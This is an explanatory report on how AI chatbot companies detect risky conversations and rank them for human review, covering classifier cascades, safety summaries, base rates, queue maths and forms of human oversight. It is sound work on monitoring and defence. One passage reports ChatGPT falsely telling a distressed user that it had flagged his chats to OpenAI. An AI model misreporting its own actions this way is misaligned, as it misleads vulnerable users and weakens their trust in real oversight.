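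Repeated detections can matter within one chat too. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations for risk factors linked to psychological harm. When a detector found a risk factor in one reply, it was more likely than usual to find the same one in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. A run of detections shows how a conversation is developing, although a single detection is poor evidence that the user is coming to harm.

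OpenAI introduced a related method for ChatGPT in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggest a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user wrote last week that he wanted to hurt his brother, and today asks when the brother's shop closes, a safety summary can change how ChatGPT answers.

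OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, measuring how often the model gave the intended safe response. That might mean calming the user, refusing harmful details or suggesting a safer alternative. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

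These figures measure the safety of ChatGPT's replies, not how many dangerous users OpenAI finds. The company gave no starting rates and didn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 52% could raise the share of safe replies from 50% to 76%, or from 20% to about 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe. The update combined the summaries with new training, and the results don't separate their effects.

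In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because an error in a summary can make ChatGPT treat an innocent user with suspicion in a later conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary chats with and without the summaries.

Keeping such notes reduces users' privacy. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, recommends looking for patterns across chats that each seem harmless, such as a user who increasingly defers to the chatbot. It also warns that this monitoring could become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the results as permanent profiles or uses them to increase engagement. Its remedies include collecting less data and giving users some control.

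### How a cascade works

Running a reasoning model on every message would be slow and expensive, so companies often arrange their detectors in a cascade. They run a cheap check on every message and a more expensive one only on the messages that the first check flags.

At the company with 10,000 chats a day, 25 of them from users planning violence, the small classifier flagged 300 chats at a threshold of 0.6, including 24 of the 25. If a reasoning model then read those 300 and kept 60, of which 22 were harmful, precision would rise from 8% to 37%, while recall would drop only from 96% to 88%. If the small classifier costs one unit per chat and the reasoning model 200, the cascade costs 70,000 units, compared with two million for running the reasoning model on all 10,000 chats.

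The first check should favour recall, because the second runs only on what the first flags. In the example, the first check missed the 25th chat, so a better reasoning model could not recover it.

TikTok's system checks videos in two stages. The first compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk videos and removes 97.5% of the traffic from further checking. A large model then judges the rest. Wang and colleagues report that this costs 1.5% as much as running the large model on every video. In a live experiment covering 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41% on average. They acknowledge that the first stage can still miss violations.

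For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a cascade in which small classifiers pick out conversations on these subjects and Safety Reasoner then applies a detailed set of categories to the model's replies. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches, partly because the company often begins with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a staged design reduced the extra computing more than 40-fold compared with its full classifier.

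### Checks during and after the conversation

A check that runs during a conversation has to be fast because the user is waiting. It can block a reply, add instructions for the model or pass the conversation to a different model. In October 2025, if a user had chosen a model without reasoning and showed acute distress, OpenAI sent the conversation to GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to calm users and direct them to crisis services, with advice from mental health experts. OpenAI also used Safety Reasoner to examine images and the output of its video generator, Sora 2, step by step. Safety Reasoner could stop the output before it reached the user.

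Checks that run after the model replies can take longer and use more material. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner this way in some cases so that users don't have to wait. Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous requests immediately, and more powerful ones later to find attempts to get round its safeguards. It also lets some users access models without those blocks.

An immediate check can mistakenly interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a student revising for a chemistry exam. A later check avoids this, but by then the model may already have given harmful instructions. The company has good reason to accept more mistaken interruptions when content could help someone kill many people. For an ambiguous remark about an employer, it makes more sense to let the conversation continue and review it afterwards.

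### Comparisons with trained classifiers and people

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared six AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to find subjects that advertisers wanted to avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. These are some of the results:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
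|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The human reviewers cost about 65 cents a video and Flash-Lite about 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the unwanted videos than the human reviewers did but also raised many more false alarms. The models did worse on videos in languages other than English. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content.

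The test probably favours the human reviewers, because the labels came from those same reviewers after a senior colleague had checked a sample. Everyone who ran the study worked for Zefr, a company in the industry, and the models are several generations old. Even so, the results support using software to find possible cases and people to confirm them, especially where a false alarm could lead to someone losing their account.

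A small model can compete with a large one if its training teaches it to follow rules. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a model on the same texts under contradictory policies. A mild insult might be a violation under one policy and acceptable under another, so the model could succeed only by reading the policy. They compared it with GPT-4o and with two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, which have fixed categories of harm. The table gives F1 scores on their own test material:

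| Harm | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | not reported | 52% |

GPT-4o scored poorly on harassment because it found only 17% of the cases, although everything it flagged was harassment. CoPE is about 1% of the size of the leading models and answers in under a fifth of a second, but its creators tested their own product, and only in English. CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% on an outside set of hate speech examples.

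Hu's larger comparison used about 1,200 items, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models flagged 33% of the harmless items on average, and all four dedicated safety classifiers flagged fewer. But two of the classifiers missed many of the harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were harms it wasn't built to detect. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu tested on a slightly wider set, missed 19.4% of the harmful items and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones.

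Harmful content is harder to detect in real traffic, where it is rare, than in tests where it is common. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, of which about 0.3% were hateful. No trained classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones too. Results were particularly poor for non-European languages. Hate speech is unusually ambiguous, so these figures don't apply directly to other harms such as malware. But companies should be wary of any accuracy figure from a test in which half the examples are harmful.

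### Fiction, jokes, a nurse and a slow threat

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to improve a scene in which a man plans to poison his wife. A small classifier may flag the request because of the plan. A large model can read the earlier chapters and apply an exception for fiction, but that exception needs a limit, since a working recipe for poison is just as dangerous in a novel. The right label also depends on the policy's purpose. All the models in Levi and colleagues' study flagged a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which was correct because advertisers wanted to avoid even fictional deaths. A team looking for real murderers would not want that video flagged. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers also confused tweets that quoted hate with tweets that expressed it.

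Dark humour is harder to classify because the joke depends on the offensive words. Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets that classifiers scored in the top 0.5% for hatefulness were offensive but not hateful. Telling a model that rude jokes are allowed helps less than one might expect. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the rules of a shopping site, which banned insults, but 0.51 under the rules of an esports chat, which allowed most of them. If an office worker writes, "One more Monday meeting and I'm burning this place down," the rest of the conversation is better evidence of his intent than the joke. If he then asks for help with a spreadsheet, a reasoning model should dismiss the flag.

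A nurse and a suicidal user might ask in the same words what dose of a sedative would be fatal for a 50-kilo patient, and a classifier that sees only that message can't tell them apart. Hu's test included harmless questions that sound dangerous, and even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on these than on ordinary toxic chat. A hospital that builds its own chatbot can state in the instructions that the users are clinical staff. The company behind a public chatbot can't confirm that a user is a nurse, but the model can explain the warning signs of an overdose and how to get urgent help, without the company having to allow a full answer or ban the user. If, a week earlier, someone using the same account had mentioned wanting to die, a safety summary noting this would give the model a strong reason to take more care.

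Most methods miss threats that develop slowly across several conversations. Suppose a man complains about his former girlfriend in one conversation, asks a week later how to find someone's new address, and two weeks after that asks when her gym is quietest. Hash matching and blocklists have nothing to match, his account activity is normal, and each message would probably score low. Safety summaries could connect the three conversations, but only if the first complaint was alarming enough for the model to make a note. Most people who complain about a former partner are no danger to anyone, so a company that made notes on all of them would keep sensitive records about many innocent users. OpenAI limits how long it keeps its notes, which protects those people but risks losing the connection in a case like this.

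### What a company can't see

Many people use a model through another company's app, which sends requests to the model through an API, a channel for communication between programs. Anthropic may then see thousands of people's messages arriving from a single customer. It invites these customers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user, which makes it easier to trace a violation to one person. Without identifiers, Anthropic may have to ask the customer to find the person responsible. Anthropic's image matching also has a limit, since Anthropic describes that check only for its own products.

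Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. A classifier can still examine text as it passes through and block a dangerous answer, but reviewers can't read back through earlier conversations, and later checks have no text to examine. Business contracts that restrict what the provider may store or read can create a similar gap. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms, because their chats contain confidential information about clients and patients.

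The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. No messages reach the developer, and there is no account to ban. OpenAI advises against using the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, but it tested them in that role before release because it knew it couldn't stop people from using them that way. Whoever runs an open-weight model can add their own classifiers, but the developer has no technical way to force them to.

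## How flagged cases are ranked for review

Detection systems flag far more conversations than reviewers can read, and most of what they flag is harmless. A trust and safety team therefore has to decide which cases its reviewers read first and which they never read.

### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

The base rate is the share of everything a system scans that is harmful. In an invented example, a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them contain a real threat of violence, so the base rate is one in a million. A small classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% scans them all. It catches 95 of the threats, but it also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, or about 100,000 a day.

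A reasoning model then checks everything the classifier flagged. It keeps 90% of the real threats and 1% of the harmless conversations. If each case takes ten minutes, a reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 36 cases.

| Checks used | Real threats flagged | Harmless chats flagged | Precision | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier only | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2,800 |
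| Small classifier, then reasoning model | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 30 |

The company saves the work of nearly 2,800 people but fails to catch 14 or 15 threats. The classifier misses five, and the reasoning model dismisses the rest.

The effect of a check is easier to see in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

The classifier multiplies the odds that a case is real by 950 and the reasoning model multiplies them by 90, for a combined factor of 85,500. This raises the odds from one in a million to about one in twelve. For half of the flagged cases to be real, the combined factor would have to be a million. Recall is already close to its maximum, so almost all of that improvement would have to come from fewer false alarms.

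These figures assume that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic, because both may mistake a realistic thriller for a threat. If the reasoning model kept 10% of the harmless conversations instead of 1%, there would be 10,000 false alarms and the company would need 280 reviewers. Recall, however, may be higher than these figures suggest, because the threats that the classifier catches are probably the more obvious ones, and the reasoning model may recognise more than 90% of them.

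OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a million people take a test with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the test will find 99 of the 100 sick people and flag 9,999 healthy ones.

The base rate even affects which model a company should choose. Hu compared models by a cost that combines both kinds of error:

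cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

The choice between two models depends on the base rate of harmful content and how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and flagged 19%. OLMo was the better choice when no more than 5% of the content was harmful and both errors counted equally. If one item in a million were harmful, a miss would have to be about 190,000 times as bad as a false alarm for Qwen to be the better choice. If a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time, a miss would have to cost about $1 million, which is far too high for a spam email but low for a murder.

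A model that often misclassifies individual cases can still be useful for ranking them. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested were unreliable at detecting hate speech, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Since roughly 0.3% of all tweets were hateful, about one in every 22 tweets in that top group would be hateful. Threats in the chatbot example are thousands of times rarer. Reviewers would have to read the top 3.2%, or 3.2 million conversations a day, to find 50 threats.

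### The ranking rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *h* the harm that a review would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of the review. The review averts *h* with probability *p* and otherwise averts nothing, so its expected benefit is *p* × *h*. The team should review the case when

p × h > c

When staff are short, many cases pass this test and nobody has time for them all. The real cost of reading one case is then the other cases that the reviewer could have read in the same time. If a review takes *t* minutes, the team should start with the cases that have the highest value of

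p × h / t

Suppose a reviewer has one hour. She could spend it all on a complicated fraud case with an expected benefit of 30, or read six simple cases worth 10 each. The six simple cases together would prevent twice as much harm, although the fraud case is worth more than any one of them.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose almost the same formula for checking AI assistants' answers. They multiply the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and by its impact, then divide by the cost of the review. They note that sorting by this ratio is only an approximation when cases take different amounts of time, because the next case on the list may take longer than the time left in the shift.

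*h* counts only the harm that a review would avert. If a user confesses to an assault he committed ten years ago, the harm was serious, but a review may prevent nothing. If the company's software would automatically ban an account for spam, a human review adds value only when the ban would have been a mistake.

Park and colleagues compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by review value on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check 144. The two rankings caught nearly the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those caught by the review-value ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 for the risk ranking. Fixed rules, not human reviewers, determined which answers counted as correctable.

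The review-value ranking also left more of the severe errors unread, because they were harder to correct. Every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence fell below the cut-off. A trust and safety team could make a similar mistake with threats from anonymous users. If the team gives these threats a low *h* because it rarely identifies the user, its reviewers will stop reading them and won't get better at handling them.

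The formula also treats each case as separate. If forty flagged messages come from the same argument, a reviewer who reads two or three may learn most of what she needs to know about the others. *CST* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that reviewers would catch more harmful messages by spreading their reading across groups of messages than by strictly following the scores. Most of its data came from one Chinese platform.

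### How social platforms rank

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that automatically removes some posts that almost certainly break the rules and ranks less certain cases for human review. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the ranking depends mainly on how severe the possible harm is, how quickly the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Previously, Facebook simply reviewed reported content in the order it arrived, and reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of which were trivial or concerned posts that clearly broke no rule.

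Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give the formula that Meta used to value the removal of a post that breaks the rules:

value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts from ranking low just because few people will see them. Suppose a mildly insulting post has a severity of 1 and will get 100,000 views, while a post recruiting for a terrorist group has a severity of 50 and will get 100. Without the constant, their values are 100,000 and 5,000, so the insult comes first. Adding a constant of 10,000 to each view count changes the values to 110,000 and 505,000, which puts the recruiting post first.

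Only one user can see a private chat, so it gets no further views and Meta's formula reduces to the constant times the severity. The number of people who might be hurt still matters, but it belongs under severity.

For chats, the closest substitute for spread is urgency. A harmful post does a little more damage with each view, so Meta prioritizes content whose estimated value is changing fastest, an idea taken from research on job scheduling. The harm from a chat may come all at once, on a particular day, but a team can still ask how much harm another hour's delay would add. An hour may determine whether a threat to hurt someone tonight can be stopped in time, but it may make no difference for a plan dated next month.

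A platform's stated priorities don't always match what it removes. Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample of tweets after five months and found only about 20% of the hateful ones gone. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and the most popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to. Hateful tweets were so rare in the sample that the study could have missed small differences, but it found no sign that Twitter prioritized the worst or most visible cases.

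### Making scores comparable

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the real frequencies, so that 30% of the cases it scores at 0.3 are harmful. Poor calibration may not affect the ranking within a single category, but it distorts the ranking when a team multiplies scores by harm to compare cases across categories. Suppose a violence classifier scores a case at 0.9 when the true probability is 0.3, and a fraud classifier correctly scores another at 0.6. If review would prevent the same amount of harm in either case, the team should review the fraud case first, but these scores rank the violence case above it.

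Hu's correction for overconfident models reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But half of the test material was harmful, and a correction fitted to such material doesn't transfer to real traffic. A score of 0.8 on a balanced test corresponds to odds of four to one. If the same evidence appears where only one conversation in a million is harmful, the probability is about four in a million. Companies therefore have to calibrate their classifiers on real conversations, which contain few harmful examples.

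Meta's system scores each post with many separate models, some trained on past decisions and others simple rules that look for certain phrases. It rescales each model's scores according to what reviewers found in the posts that model flagged, and uses the highest rescaled score. The system updates the scaling every five minutes. It also sends reviewers some posts mainly because a model's reliability is uncertain, since it gets no feedback on posts that nobody reads.

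This helped after the European football championship final in 2021, when people posted racist emojis about Black players. Meta quickly added a rule that looked for those emojis in discussions of football, and the system learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give it. In an experiment covering about two million reviews that August, the new system raised the total value of the reviewed content by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new one.

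### When a model should defer to a person

Deferral means a model decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. The simplest version uses two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends those in between to reviewers.

Deferral works only if a model's confidence predicts its errors well. Hu measured how much deferral could help by removing the half of the items about which each model was least confident. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% on the remaining half. OLMo-2-7B improved much less and was still wrong 24.7% of the time, because it was highly confident in many of its wrong answers.

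A second model can learn to predict those errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained one on signals such as the probabilities behind a moderator model's answer and the confidence that the model reported. If *s* is the estimated probability that the moderator model is right, a person should take over when

(1 − s) × cost of an error > cost of a review

In one set of experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, with the error's cost measured by the business the company would lose. At that ratio, a review is worth paying for only if the model is more likely than not to be wrong. If an error could kill someone, even a 1% chance of one easily justifies ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

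Bachar and colleagues also let the moderator model give a reason for its uncertainty. If the model lacks evidence, for instance because a video has no transcript, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, it goes to the policy team, since another reviewer would have the same problem. Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered made it overconfident, so they left this out of their reported results.

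Fixed thresholds don't account for how busy reviewers are. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes sending a post to a reviewer only if the review is expected to prevent more loss than it causes by delaying other posts. The delay is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post that would be reviewed on a quiet night might not be on election day. In simulations, this method did substantially better than rules that didn't account for the queue. However, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, which makes deferral look better than it is.

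The method also reserves some reviews for the posts that would most improve the classifier. The classifier is trained on reviewers' decisions, so if it never sends them a certain kind of post, it can keep misjudging such posts indefinitely.

Deferral research mostly concerns decisions that software could make alone, such as removing a post. But at OpenAI, people assess whether to report a user to the police, however certain the classifier is. In these cases, if everything else is equal, a reviewer should read a chat with a 95% chance of being a real threat before one with a 50% chance, even though the classifier is less certain about the second.

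### How a backlog grows

In the chatbot example, 1,086 cases reach reviewers each day. Thirty reviewers can read only 1,080, so the company needs 31, who can read 1,116. That leaves room for only 30 more cases than usual.

Suppose a shooting is in the news and flags rise by 20% for a week because people are asking about it. About 1,303 cases arrive each day, 187 more than the reviewers can read. By the end of the week, 1,309 cases are waiting. When the news fades, the team reduces the backlog by 30 cases a day and needs more than six weeks to catch up. If the company had employed 35 reviewers, the backlog would have reached 301 and been cleared within two days of the surge ending.

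Ordinary fluctuations cause delays too. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test staffing plans. In one test, moving a queue of cases to reviewers in Texas added 3% to their work and raised the share of time they were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to finish a case rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. A team whose reviewers are never idle is therefore likely to respond slowly.

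Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the length of a queue to the wait:

cases waiting = arrival rate × waiting time

A company can use the rate at which cases arrive to turn a response target into a limit on the queue. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets such a target for alerts sent to a person the user has chosen when the user may be at risk of self-harm. Trained staff review every alert before it goes out and aim to finish in under an hour. Suppose a chatbot company that receives about 45 cases an hour had the same target. A ten-minute review would leave 50 minutes for waiting, so on average no more than 38 cases should be in the queue. If the queue stays at 76, the average wait is 100 minutes and the company misses its target.

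The law concerns long-run averages, so some cases can wait five hours even when the average wait is acceptable. If the team counts urgent and routine cases together, a short average wait may also hide a long wait for the urgent ones, so it should set a separate limit for each category.

Strict ranking creates another problem, because a case near the bottom may wait forever as new ones keep arriving above it. Makhijani and colleagues describe a formula that adds a growing bonus for time spent in the queue:

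priority = probability of escalation + α × waiting term

With a larger α, fewer cases miss their deadline, but the most urgent ones wait longer. The simulator let Facebook compare values of α before using one on real cases.

### Why nobody can read every crisis conversation

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlapped. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February but gave no new percentages. If the percentages hadn't changed, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

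OpenAI warns that such estimates are sensitive to how it measures them. If its detector wrongly counted 0.05% of all users, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15% estimate.

Reading one conversation for each of the 1.35 million people, at ten minutes each, would take about 5,400 reviewers every day. Meta had around 15,000 reviewers in 2021, so a large company could employ that many. The bigger problem is that any detector would also flag other people. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 1.2 million of the 1.35 million, plus 9 million others. The company would need about 40,000 reviewers, and nearly nine in ten of the users whose private conversations they read would not have been planning suicide.

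For most of these users, the chatbot's own reply matters more than a human review, because it comes immediately and costs almost nothing. The ranking rule prioritises cases where a person can do something the model can't, such as alerting a contact the user has chosen. Even when only selected cases go to review, there can be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up.

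### A possible massacre and a probable assault

Suppose two cases are at the top of the queue. In one, a user has asked about crowd sizes at a festival and about homemade explosives, and the calibrated probability that he is planning an attack is 1%. In the other, a man has written that he will beat up his neighbour, and the probability that he means it is 60%. The team counts the harm of the assault as 1. It estimates that the attack would kill 20 people and counts each death as 50 assaults, so the attack's harm is 1,000.

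| | Possible mass attack | Probable assault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the threat is real | 1% | 60% |
| Harm if it happens | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that a review would prevent it | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm averted | 5 | 0.3 |
| Minutes to review | 30 | 10 |
| Harm averted per minute | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The possible attack ranks first by a wide margin, even though it is 60 times less likely to be real and takes three times as long to review. This seems right, and giving extra weight to very grave outcomes, as severity grades often do, would widen the margin further.

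However, the result depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If the true probability is below 0.18%, the assault should come first. Few classifiers can distinguish a probability of 1% from 0.1%, because mass attacks are too rare to provide many real examples for calibration. The team should treat the margin as much less certain than it looks in the table.

Timing can also reverse the order. If the man says he is going next door tonight and the festival is three weeks away, the reviewer should read the assault case first. That delays the festival case by ten minutes, which will almost certainly make no difference, while a delay of half an hour could be too long for the neighbour.

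The rule becomes harder to accept as the number of cases grows. Suppose 300 users each have a 1% chance of planning a mass attack. Reading all their conversations would take 150 hours and probably uncover about three real plans. If the team followed the ranking strictly, reviewers would not look at any probable assault until they had finished this reading, and some of the victims would be in hospital by then.

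A team can reserve part of its reviewers' time for lower-priority categories instead of reviewing categories in strict order. Makhijani and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation, using a 60:40 split of reviewers' time between two groups. The strict order did better when reviewers were scarcest, but the split did better with more reviewers. A small team may therefore have to leave cases of probable assault unread to look for massacres, while a larger one can reserve some time for both.

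Shorter first reviews also save time, and OpenAI keeps in-depth investigation for a limited number of cases. If five-minute first reviews rule out 270 of the 300 possible attackers, those reviews take 25 hours and full reviews of the other 30 take 15. The total is 40 hours instead of 150, which leaves the team 110 hours for cases like the neighbour's.

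## What human reviewers do and how reliable they are

The ranking determines only which conversations a reviewer opens. The outcome for the user then depends on how much power the reviewer has over it and how good her judgment is.

### Four kinds of human oversight

"Human oversight" can mean at least four different arrangements, and each catches different errors.

With a human in the loop, a person decides every case before anything happens to the user. For example, OpenAI staff review each trusted contact alert before it goes out. Reviewers can stop false alarms before they do any damage, but review delays every case.

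When a reviewer has a veto, the software acts unless she stops it. For example, a company could schedule a ban to take effect in two hours and let a reviewer cancel it before then. This is faster than waiting for her approval, but if she is busy the ban goes ahead, and the records may not show whether she agreed with it or never saw it.

With sampling, a person checks some of the decisions that software or junior staff have already made, as Facebook's supervisors did with front-line moderators. Most users get no help from this, since nobody rechecks their case. Sampling works best against repeated mistakes, such as a classifier repeatedly banning people for quoting song lyrics.

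In an appeals process, a person looks at a decision only after the user complains. Appeals can correct a wrongful ban but not a wrongly dismissed case. If a reviewer dismisses a man's threats against a woman, he has no reason to appeal, and she doesn't know that anyone made a decision.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 accounts for spam, 100 of which belong to innocent customers, and misses another 300 spammers. Reviewers correctly judge 90% of the cases they read. If reviewers can veto bans, they have time to read 200 cases, chosen at random, before the bans take effect. If they check a sample, they read 50. If they handle appeals, they hear from 40 of the innocent customers and 60 of the spammers.

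| Arrangement | Cases read | Wrongful bans prevented or reversed | Spammers wrongly let off | Missed spammers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| A person can veto | 200 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A person checks a sample | 50 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 0 |
| A person hears appeals | 100 | 36 | 6 | 0 |

Having reviewers decide each case prevents the most wrongful bans, but it also lets off 90 spammers, because reviewers misjudge one in ten of the 900. Appeals correct the most errors for each case read, but the 36 customers who win their appeals lose their accounts for a while, and the 60 who never complain stay banned. Reviewing the sample corrects very few errors, but it gives the team a rough estimate of how many bans are wrong. In this example the estimate would be too high. Only one ban in ten is wrong, but reviewers would overturn about 9 of the 50, or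 nearly one in five, because half of the bans they overturn are correct.

None of the arrangements finds the 300 spammers the classifier missed. Reviewers could find some by sampling accounts that nobody had flagged, but this hardly works for rare harms. If one conversation in a million contains a real threat, reading 10,000 at random gives a 1% chance of finding one.

Bluesky, a social network, uses both software and human moderators, and harmful posts still get past them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers judged Bluesky posts independently and a third settled their disagreements. They rated 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated as unsafe and the rest, about one in six, as harmless. They rated 2.7% of a random selection of posts as unsafe.

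Chatbot users may believe that someone is reviewing their conversation when nobody is. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid state that developed during his chats with ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was not searching chats for signs of psychological distress in early 2025, so even excellent reviewers would have had no such cases to read.

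### How OpenAI reviews a flagged conversation

The warehouse example followed the procedure for threats of violence that OpenAI described in April 2026. A reviewer looks at more than the flagged message because software can flag a worrying phrase without determining what the user intends.

The reviewer then considers whether the user broke the usage policy and whether he may become violent. The answers can differ. A teenager who asks for a fake bomb threat to get out of an exam breaks the policy but probably doesn't intend to bomb anything. A man who writes only that his brother "will be sorry on Sunday" hasn't asked for anything forbidden, but he may be dangerous.

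Depending on the answers, the reviewer dismisses the case, lowers its priority, finds a violation, or escalates it. If the violation warrants a ban, the company aims to close the account immediately.

For the most serious cases, investigators rate the overall risk using structured criteria, which the company's statement doesn't list. In general, structured assessment means that the assessor answers a fixed set of questions before reaching an overall judgment. For the man with the brother, an investigator might record:

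| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has he named a target? | Yes, his brother |
| Has he mentioned a means? | No |
| Has he given a time? | Yes, Sunday |
| Has he prepared? | He asked when his brother's shop closes |
| Has the company flagged him before? | Once, for a threat against the same brother |

Written answers let a colleague see where she disagrees. They also make it harder for an investigator to base a decision on one shocking sentence alone.

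OpenAI's flexible criteria would let it report this man to the police even though he hasn't mentioned a means. But they could also lead two investigators with the same answers to different decisions, and an outsider can't easily tell which of them applied the criteria properly.

Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. For example, some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of stabbing a relative, which horrify them and which they don't want to act on. An untrained reader could mistake a description of these thoughts for a plan, while an expert might recognise the disorder. But an expert who advises on a chat has much less information than one who meets a patient, because she can't question the user, speak to his family or see his medical records.

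A careful procedure can still end in the wrong decision. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge user's chats months before the shooting and saw no imminent threat. The April statement doesn't give the number of reviewers, the time they spend on a case or how often they overrule the software.

According to a Pulitzer Center report, an overstretched team has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages. A former reviewer named Sarah felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to hurt others.

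The two descriptions are compatible, because reviewers may handle each case with care and still open many of them too late. A team that falls behind can let its queue grow, which the company will notice, or spend less time on each case, which is harder to see from outside. Shorter reviews are especially risky for chats, because the evidence may be forty messages before the one the software flagged.

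### How often reviewers agree

When two trained reviewers reach opposite conclusions about the same conversation, at least one is wrong or the rule is unclear, so researchers use agreement as a rough test of reliability. The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree is misleading when harm is rare, because two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

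κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

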